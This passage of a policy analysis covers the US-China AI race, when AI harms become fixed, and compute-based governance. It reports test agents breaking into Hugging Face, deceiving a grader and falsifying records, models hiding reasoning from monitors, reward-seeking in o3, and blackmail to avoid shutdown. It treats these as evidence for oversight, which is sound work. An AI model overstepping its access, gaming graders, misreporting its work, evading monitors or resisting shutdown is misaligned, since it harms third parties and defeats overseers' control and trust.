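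Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more persuasively that a country can influence whether its rival races. Unlike the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, who choose once and in secret, the two sides can watch each other, make offers and threats, and respond over several years. If the United States announces that it will do whatever it takes to win, China has more reason to race. Aschenbrenner would reply that an offer of restraint is worth little if nobody can check that the other side has accepted it.

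They also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. A large lead in AI might let one country dominate another, but a small one might not. The rival could also steal the leader's model, copy it through distillation or sabotage it. Supporters can answer that a small lead might grow quickly once AI does most AI research. It might, but such fast progress would leave the leader very little time to check each new system.

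If racing doubles the speed of progress, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Supporters of racing reply that researchers can learn more about alignment from more capable models and use them to do some of the work. They may well be right about technical research. But more capable models cannot do much to speed up legislation or arms-control talks. Solving alignment also would not stop someone from misusing an obedient superintelligence or starting a war to prevent a rival from building one.

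The greatest weakness in the argument that a lead allows time for safety work is that the leader may never be willing to use that time. Every month of extra testing gives a rival a month to catch up, so there will always be a reason to postpone it. If the American lead is about six months, the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner imagined would use up all of it, unless slower American progress also slowed the Chinese companies that learn from American models. Supporters could make their promise more credible by saying in advance which dangers would justify a delay and how long it could last. Trump said in September that he wanted to keep the lead, but he did not say what would persuade him to use it for safety.

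### How China answered

The case for racing also assumes that China is racing or soon will be. China's public response to Amodei's September essay does not settle whether that is true, because Chinese officials focused on his request that the United States stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment.

Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, report that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for all parties to work together and condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times described the CEO's essay as a Cold War playbook for containing China. The Commerce Ministry rejected American security agencies' accusation that Chinese developers were maliciously distilling American models, saying that many AI companies use distillation and that the United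 States wanted a monopoly.

Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers, and *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) summarises their views. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people say its technology will decide national security and the future of civilisation. A state newspaper chose these experts, so they may not represent Chinese researchers in general, but Xiang identified a real tension in Amodei's plan.

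Other Chinese statements show some concern about safety. The head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. At the November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi said AI should stay under human control and asked for cooperation on safety, while Trump warned against regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's remarks are hard to reconcile with Trump's earlier claim that both countries wanted to leave AI as it was. But China gave up nothing when Xi made them, and they do not show that it would accept limits on its own companies or let foreigners inspect its data centres.

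Lizzi Lee, a China specialist at the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States was restricting China's access to computing power. The planned hotline for AI incidents is one possible answer, because each country could warn the other about a runaway system without giving up any chips. A joint slowdown like the one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would be much harder to combine with export controls, because China would have to accept limits on its progress from a country openly trying to keep it behind.

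## Whether harm is settled before release

The five views differ first on when the last good chance to prevent a harm comes. Rules on use come too late for a harm that happens inside an AI company before any outsider has the model, or for one that training makes unavoidable, even if it appears only years later. Most of the evidence on this dates from 2026, and it varies widely between stages.

### The attack on Hugging Face

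In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model behind most of the attack as an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Two shorter accounts, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on 26 August. Two METR staff members and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research wrote the METR account.

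The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", some data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some agents that were stuck found ways to get online and to leave each other messages in a shared system for installing software. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had concluded from a published paper that the automatic grader would also check how they got each flag, so they looked for ways to deceive the grader.

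Some agents searched Hugging Face for clues about the grader. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and by the next day agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined anyway to help the group. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. The attack was pointless because OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

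The known damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data and internal credentials, and The Record reported that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or software. Dubach (2026), who summarised Hugging Face's findings on his blog, says the material the agents reached included five customer datasets. He cautions that the lack of a harmful software change does not prove the agents were unable to make one. The agents later also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Since many developers download models from Hugging Face, an attack meant to do damage could have been much worse.

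OpenAI and METR differ about the agents' motive. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. On METR's account, they were trying to deceive the system that judged them, which is closer to what people fear from misaligned AI than copying an answer is. METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The falsifications it saw were small tests, and the agents that gave a reason said they were trying to fool the automatic grader, not people.

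METR's access was unusually good, but it had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they would study and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well the company's safeguards worked, so the main evidence on both questions comes from OpenAI.

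### Was the attack preventable?

OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during a training run for new research models, and agents reached the internet later that month. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before an internal alert led OpenAI to its own agents.

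The agents ran without many of the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. In later experiments, adding the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT made attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI also has a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

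OpenAI produced these figures itself, with hindsight. If they are roughly right, the harm occurred before release, but training had not made it inevitable. A precaution that OpenAI already used elsewhere would probably have stopped it. The incident is therefore strong evidence for rules on internal testing, and weaker evidence that nobody can control such agents.

This case is also difficult for anyone who wants to govern only what customers do, because there was no customer to prosecute. A test required only before release would not have covered the model either, since OpenAI never planned to release it.

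### Other incidents and models that stay inside

Anthropic has reported milder incidents. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access during testing after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection, but they did not technically escape their test environment. The Decoder, citing METR, says that Anthropic has reported agents escaping to cheat on tasks. The two accounts may describe different incidents. Even in Axios' milder account, a small mistake by staff was enough for a model to get into systems it had no permission to enter.

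METR has documented dozens more cases across the major AI developers, so the problem extends beyond two companies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. They included attempts to create fake identities online and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Without the number of tests, we can't tell how often the models misbehave, but the behaviour is not limited to one training run.

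Companies also use models internally without releasing them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but the model could still damage the company's own systems or introduce faults into the code and data that the company uses to build the next one.

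AI companies may keep more of their models unreleased. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), the report that VandeHei and Allen mentioned, relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told Mills that the newest models were difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. Some insiders think this can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

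Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check the tests they describe. But the debate she reports points to a problem for regulation, because if companies respond to danger by keeping their strongest models for themselves, more of the risk moves to a stage that rules on release or customers cannot cover.

### What training leaves behind

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what people want, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader seems to reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want.

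*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

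| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the model had cared mainly about what its developer wanted, the results would have been reversed, because the leaders wanted honesty in the first case. The later version followed the grader much more closely. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend in coding tasks where the grader and the users differed only in the style they preferred, though its strength varied by task. They also tested a version of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat. It shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

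These results come from one o3 training run without any safety training, so they do not show that the released o3 behaved this way. They matter mainly for testing. A model that aims for a high score from its grader may also do well on a safety test, because the test has a grader too. Developers who punish bad behaviour may only teach such a model what this particular grader rewards. An auditor who sees only the finished model could easily miss the problem, and would have a better chance of finding it by comparing versions from different points in training.

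Good behaviour can carry over as well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with older Claude models that, in fictional dilemmas, sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training material it fell to about 1%.

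The researchers got equally good results with about a twenty-eighth of the material when they instead trained the model on conversations in which a *user* had an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. The model then behaved better when it faced a dilemma itself, and did better on a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

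Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was also designed to make the model harmless. The experiment does not show that the benefits would survive training that rewards only capability, as in the work of Højmark and colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encourages cheating.

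Their results also show that relying on tests can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it, so a regulator who looked only at that test would have thought the problem solved. But in situations far from its training, the model still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

The order of training matters too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on.

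The studies support the claim that training creates lasting tendencies, some of which are hard to see, but not the stronger claim that these tendencies are permanent. In Højmark's experiment, a little further training moved the later o3 between 87% and 9%, but it did so by changing what the model had learned about the grader and may not have changed the underlying tendency.

Companies can also add protections around a finished model. OpenAI reports that its model Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, somebody who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also watches for suspicious accounts and applies stricter limits to them.

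### What release makes irreversible

In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the clearest measurement yet of the hacking ability that could leave a lab. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with fairly strong security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Both Astra models broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

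Progress has been fast. The AI Security Institute reports that in the spring, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier test, an attack on a small, poorly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

The December test made the attack easier than it would usually be in real life. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A subscriber to the public version of Astra could not expect the same result when using it to attack a bank. The bank's security team might also notice an intruder that needs five hours to do its work.

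For an open-weight model of the same ability, leaving out safeguards would not make the test less realistic, since an attacker could remove them. The test would still overstate the risk to well-defended companies because it has no security team, but it would not overstate the risk to the many schools and hospitals that are poorly defended.

It is uncertain when such an open-weight model will exist. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber skills, and it later found a smaller gap. It warned, though, that the gap does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability. If the earlier lag of 6 to 10 months held, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive between about May and September 2027.

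Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Roughly, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and then released Astra as a hosted service. Because it kept the weights, it can still tighten those safeguards or withdraw the model.

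Defenders reasonably complain that this arrangement can block their work. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack in July, the safety filters on leading hosted models blocked their requests because the material looked like hacking. They used an open-weight model on their own computers instead. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Giving verified security teams special access to hosted models could meet much of this need, if they can get it before an emergency.

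### Harms that appear in use

Other harms depend much more on products, customers and institutions. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the attorneys general accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has yet decided whether the accusations are true.

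Training affects how a chatbot answers someone in distress, so a developer can prevent some harm before release. But much also depends on product decisions, such as whether the chatbot checks a user's age, how it is advertised to parents, and whether it directs a person in danger to human help. The same model may be harmless to a programmer and dangerous to a lonely 13-year-old. A law that applied only above a certain amount of training computation would not address most of these product decisions, and a company could make the same mistakes with a small model.

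The link with training is even weaker for propaganda. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned in October. According to OpenAI, the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who did not know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

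Most of this work required only a model that could write a competent article or document. The operators' success depended on the false research centre and on editors who did not check their contributors' identities. OpenAI could find the accounts because it hosted the model. If the operators had used an open-weight model, the remaining defences would have been the editors, the social media platforms and the governments that issued denials.

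AI can put people out of work even if nobody misuses it. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people companies never hired, and according to the study, AI is a possible cause.

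AI is only one possible cause of the gap between actual jobs and the trend line. Interest rates and heavy hiring just after the pandemic could also explain part of it, and the trend line is only a rough guide to how many jobs would otherwise exist. But if AI is responsible for a third of the gap, or 500,000 jobs, no safety test would have detected the problem, because the models would have been working as their customers wished. The remedies would have to come from employers, schools and tax authorities. Slower development would give them more time, but they would still have to work out what to do.

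### The first and last chance to prevent each harm

The table shows when somebody could first act against each kind of harm, and the last stage at which prevention is still realistic.

| Harm | Earliest chance | Latest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attack other systems during a company's tests | Training: stop rewarding cheating | Internal testing: isolate and monitor the agents |
| A model conceals aims its developer did not intend | Training: change the data and rewards | Internal use or later, but before the model can evade monitoring and shutdown |
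| Criminals attack a network with a hosted model | Before training: decide whether to build the ability | Use: screen requests, close accounts and repair software |
| Criminals attack a network with an open-weight model | Before training: decide whether to build the ability | Release for the developer; use for defenders, who can still repair their software |
| A chatbot endangers a vulnerable person | Training: improve its answers | Use: check ages, change the product and involve human helpers |
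| A government spreads propaganda | Release: decide who gets access and how to watch accounts | Use: ban accounts and expose false sources |
| Companies hire fewer people | Before training: decide which abilities to develop | Use: change hiring, education and taxes |

Even when a harm could still be prevented after a model's release, it is sometimes better to act earlier. A developer can withhold one dangerous model more easily than thousands of hospitals can repair their software. Harm to jobs may be better addressed after release, because refusing to build a useful model would also deprive people of its benefits, and governments have other ways to help workers.

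### Which views the evidence supports

The lawsuits, the propaganda and the missing jobs support the case for governing use, because rules on use address these harms more directly than any limit on training could. But in two of the three cases the developer also runs the product, so rules on use must apply to AI companies too.

The attack on Hugging Face is a reason for testing and auditing, as long as auditors can examine training and internal experiments as well as finished models. OpenAI had a suitable monitor but did not apply it where it was needed, a kind of gap an embedded evaluator might notice. The cyber results are also a strong reason to make decisions about open weights before publication.

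Supporters of pacing can point out that models went from struggling with a weak network to reliably breaking into a stronger one in less than a year, and that OpenAI's staff missed two months of warnings. However, better procedures might have been enough without slower development. The case for pacing is stronger if Mills's sources are right that researchers don't yet know how to control the newest models.

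The evidence for a halt is less direct. A halt makes most sense if training can produce a system that nobody can contain afterwards. The July agents were not like that, since they wrote down what they were doing and a monitor could have read it. Højmark's results and the reports of hidden reasoning make it more plausible that a future system would be harder to catch, but they don't establish it.

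The incident began at a leading American company, so a democracy's lead in AI did not prevent it. Such a lead can still give defenders some months to use a powerful model before their enemies have one.

The case for governing use would be stronger if serious incidents almost stopped once companies applied their best safeguards to all internal work, if evidence showed that ordinary safety training removes the preference for pleasing the grader, or if alert security teams regularly kept out models like Astra in tests. Earlier controls would be easier to justify if agents got past monitors that were switched on, if the preference for pleasing the grader survived safety training in a released model, or if criminals used an open-weight model to break into well-defended companies.

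Much of this evidence will exist only inside AI companies. METR has proposed that these companies keep systematic records of such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth. Without this, outsiders will hear mainly about incidents that companies choose to disclose or that reach computers outside the company.

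## Whether development can be controlled

Acting before release only helps if governments can find the developers and make them comply. Critics of early controls often say that's hopeless because people will build whatever they know how to build. Supporters usually answer that training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, which governments can track and withhold. Better training methods have weakened this argument, though it still partly holds.

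### Why governments look to chips

Developers need data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns), skilled people and computing power. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the easiest of these to govern. Anyone can easily copy data or a published method. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the encryption method RSA, and failed. A chip, however, is a physical object, and nobody else can use it while one developer is using its full capacity. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make chips governable: they are detectable, excludable (people can be denied access to them) and quantifiable, and their supply chain is concentrated. All four properties look somewhat different at the end of 2026 than they did when the paper was written in early 2024.

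Large clusters of chips are detectable because they need so much electricity and cooling. A cluster of 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and in 2023 only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity of roughly 100 megawatts or more. Leading developers now use even bigger clusters, which are easier to find. But a satellite image cannot show what the chips are computing, and most data centres also do other work. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

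Computing power is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes. A government has much less control over a chip that has left the country, which is why the US Commerce Department's November rule covers exports to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

Chips are quantifiable too, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. An outsider has more difficulty working out how much computation went into a particular model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so he can see figures that a regulator would have to demand.

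The supply chain remains concentrated, but less so in chip design. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for designing data-centre AI chips at more than 90%. Google and Amazon now train large models on chips of their own design, though they still rely on TSMC to make them, and TSMC relies on one Dutch company, ASML, for its most advanced machines. Huawei sells Chinese-made AI chips. Export controls give China a strong reason to build a supply chain that no foreign government can cut off, so using them now may make them less effective later.

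Governments have hardly used control over computing power to govern AI development inside their own borders. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on developers, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered companies that provide computing power. Current state laws mostly use the amount of computation to determine whom they cover, and don't let officials stop a training run by controlling access to computing power.

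### The same ability for less computation

Kaplan says that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) adds that an Anthropic employee confirmed that the count includes reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that the company's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

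California's law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A company such as Anthropic becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a single model above that threshold. But a Claude model below the threshold is not legally a frontier model, so Anthropic would not have to publish the report the law requires when a frontier model is released, even if no other company had a better model. Chinese models can also fall below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the law would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones.

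Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better methods reduce the computation a developer needs. They first put 179 models on one scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 standard tests. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models had taken overlapping sets of tests, the team could use the formula to compare models that had never taken the same test.

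They then related ability to training computation, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the methods. Models within each generation of Meta's LLaMA share a training recipe, so k was estimated by comparing small and large models within three generations. It averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

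This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on k and only three model families had enough data. LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and the team could not explain the difference. Their full range is 1 (no gain) to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, they got a factor of 9, with a range of 3 to 40. They also had to assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs, which may be wrong.

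The next table shows how different rates would affect a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. A factor of 3 is the estimate that Scher and colleagues used for their draft agreement. The last column assumes a 90-day run on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100 in training.

| Yearly gain | Needed in one year | Needed in two years | Chips for a 90-day run in two years |
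|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |
| 20 times | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 80 |

At the central rate, a run that needs about 40 megawatts today would need little more than 1 megawatt in two years, and a developer could hide it in an ordinary industrial building. (These figures use the H100's power consumption. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so the real figures would be lower.)

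A fixed threshold can still identify the companies that train the largest models, which may be all a transparency law needs, but it cannot keep a particular ability out of reach for long. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, but if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that falls below California's threshold will fall below the EU's about 15 months later. At the same rate, the draft agreement's ban on runs above 10^24 would stop anyone from reproducing a 10^26 model for about two and a half years. Regulators could lower the limit every year to keep up, but they would soon be supervising universities and small companies. This is why Scher and colleagues wanted to ban research into better methods.

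Efficiency may now be improving faster than the data from 2025 indicate. In November, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported. If that meant two years of efficiency gains now took one year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 36 each year instead of 6. But METR was measuring development as a whole, and some of the extra speed may have gone into things other than efficiency.

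### What chips still limit

Kaplan nevertheless calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to try out new methods, and most trials never become part of a finished model. Companies also need it to run their models. Running a thousand agents at once takes far more chips than running one, however much they cost to train.

The estimates by Ho and colleagues fit this view. On their scale, frontier models gained about 0.55 points of ability a year, and would have gained about 0.3 from better methods alone. Without increases in training computation, progress would have been a little over half as fast. A limit on all computing for research could slow progress further, because researchers would have fewer chips for finding better methods. This is a reason to limit a company's total research computing rather than single training runs.

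Controlling chips does much less to limit some dangers. Sastry and colleagues warn about narrow models that need little computation, such as those specialised for military use or biology. A computing threshold high enough to exempt most businesses will also exempt these models.

### Other ways to decide whom a law covers

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* sets out how the state must review its definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. The table uses two of these criteria to compare the current trigger with three alternatives.

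| Trigger | Can the company tell before training? | Can outsiders check? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in one training run | Yes | Only with access to company records | Efficient models |
| Ability of the finished model | Only by forecasting | Yes, if they can test the model | Abilities that the test does not bring out |
| Spending on research | Yes | Yes, with audited accounts | Followers who spend little |
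| Total computing used for research | Yes | Partly, by counting chips and inspecting their use | Research disguised as something else |

A test of ability comes closest to measuring what people fear, but nobody can run it until the developer has built the model. Choosing the right measure is also hard. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits based partly on perplexity, and Kaplan replied with three objections to using loss, the logarithm of perplexity. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

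Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly but still write excellent code. They would accept perplexity limits as part of a larger set of rules. Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

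A law can cover some of the gaps by combining triggers. SB 27, a California bill of December 2026, would limit the share of computing that some developers may use for frontier research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill covers a developer only if it spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past 12 months and has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. The spending test protects small companies, and the lower computation threshold should cover more of today's efficient models. But a developer that followed the leaders while spending less than $1 billion would be exempt, because it must meet both tests to be covered.

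Who a law covers matters less if the government cannot act on what it learns. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations for independent testing at every stage of development, and for state powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement. A shutdown order would reach only the copies of a model on the developer's own computers.

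### How abilities reach other developers

Even perfect control over the leading companies would not stop other developers from training their own models on the leading models' answers (distillation). A leading company can close suspicious accounts and hide its model's reasoning, but it cannot refuse every question whose answer would be useful for training, because ordinary customers ask the same questions.

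Distillation is also a problem for compute thresholds. The student model benefits from all the compute used to train its teacher, but none of it counts towards the student's total. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate for this reason. A law could require developers to add the compute used to generate the training answers, but a company that distils a foreign rival's model cannot know how much compute the rival used for training.

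A thief who steals a model's weights does not need to train anything, and the victim might not notice. Methods are easier to take than weights, since a researcher who changes jobs remembers them. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result sixfold each year, a developer whose methods are six months behind the leader's needs about 2.4 times as much computation, but one leak of the right methods could close that gap.

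Publishing a model's weights spreads its abilities most widely. The best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones on average, though they may still lack the leading model's newest ability, which may be the dangerous one.

Slowing the leader should slow followers somewhat, but mostly after they have caught up, because until then they can keep learning from the leader's existing model. Suppose a follower is six months behind, the leader pauses for nine months, and half of the follower's speed comes from copying. The follower catches up after six months. It then has nobody to copy, so it moves at half speed for the last three months and ends the pause six weeks ahead. A follower that made all its own discoveries would end up three months ahead. Nobody has measured how much of followers' progress comes from copying, and the argument for one developer slowing down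 on its own depends heavily on this number.

The leader can give followers less to copy by keeping its best models and methods secret. But secrecy also keeps the public from learning how fast AI is advancing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. This is a reasonable compromise, although readers have to take much on trust.

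### Checking on a rival

The United States and China would find it very hard to establish that kind of trust. An agreement to limit AI would require knowing at least where the chips are and what they are computing.

To answer the first question, Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry of AI chips. Each chip would have an identity, and its owner would report every sale or move. Because so few factories make the chips, governments could record new ones as they are made. Older chips would be harder to register, because companies have already sold millions of them and some have been smuggled.

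Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips at a registered data centre instead of all of them. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and the owner secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those used, provided they can tell what a chip has been used for. If better methods let the owner do the same run with 100 chips, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 chips to bring it back to 95%.

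Telling what a chip has been doing is harder. In one proposed scheme, chips would store occasional snapshots of a model's weights, and inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training to check the owner's records. The inspections would have to avoid revealing the model to a foreign government. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to recognize, because the model spends much of its time writing answers for a grader to score, which looks a lot like serving customers.

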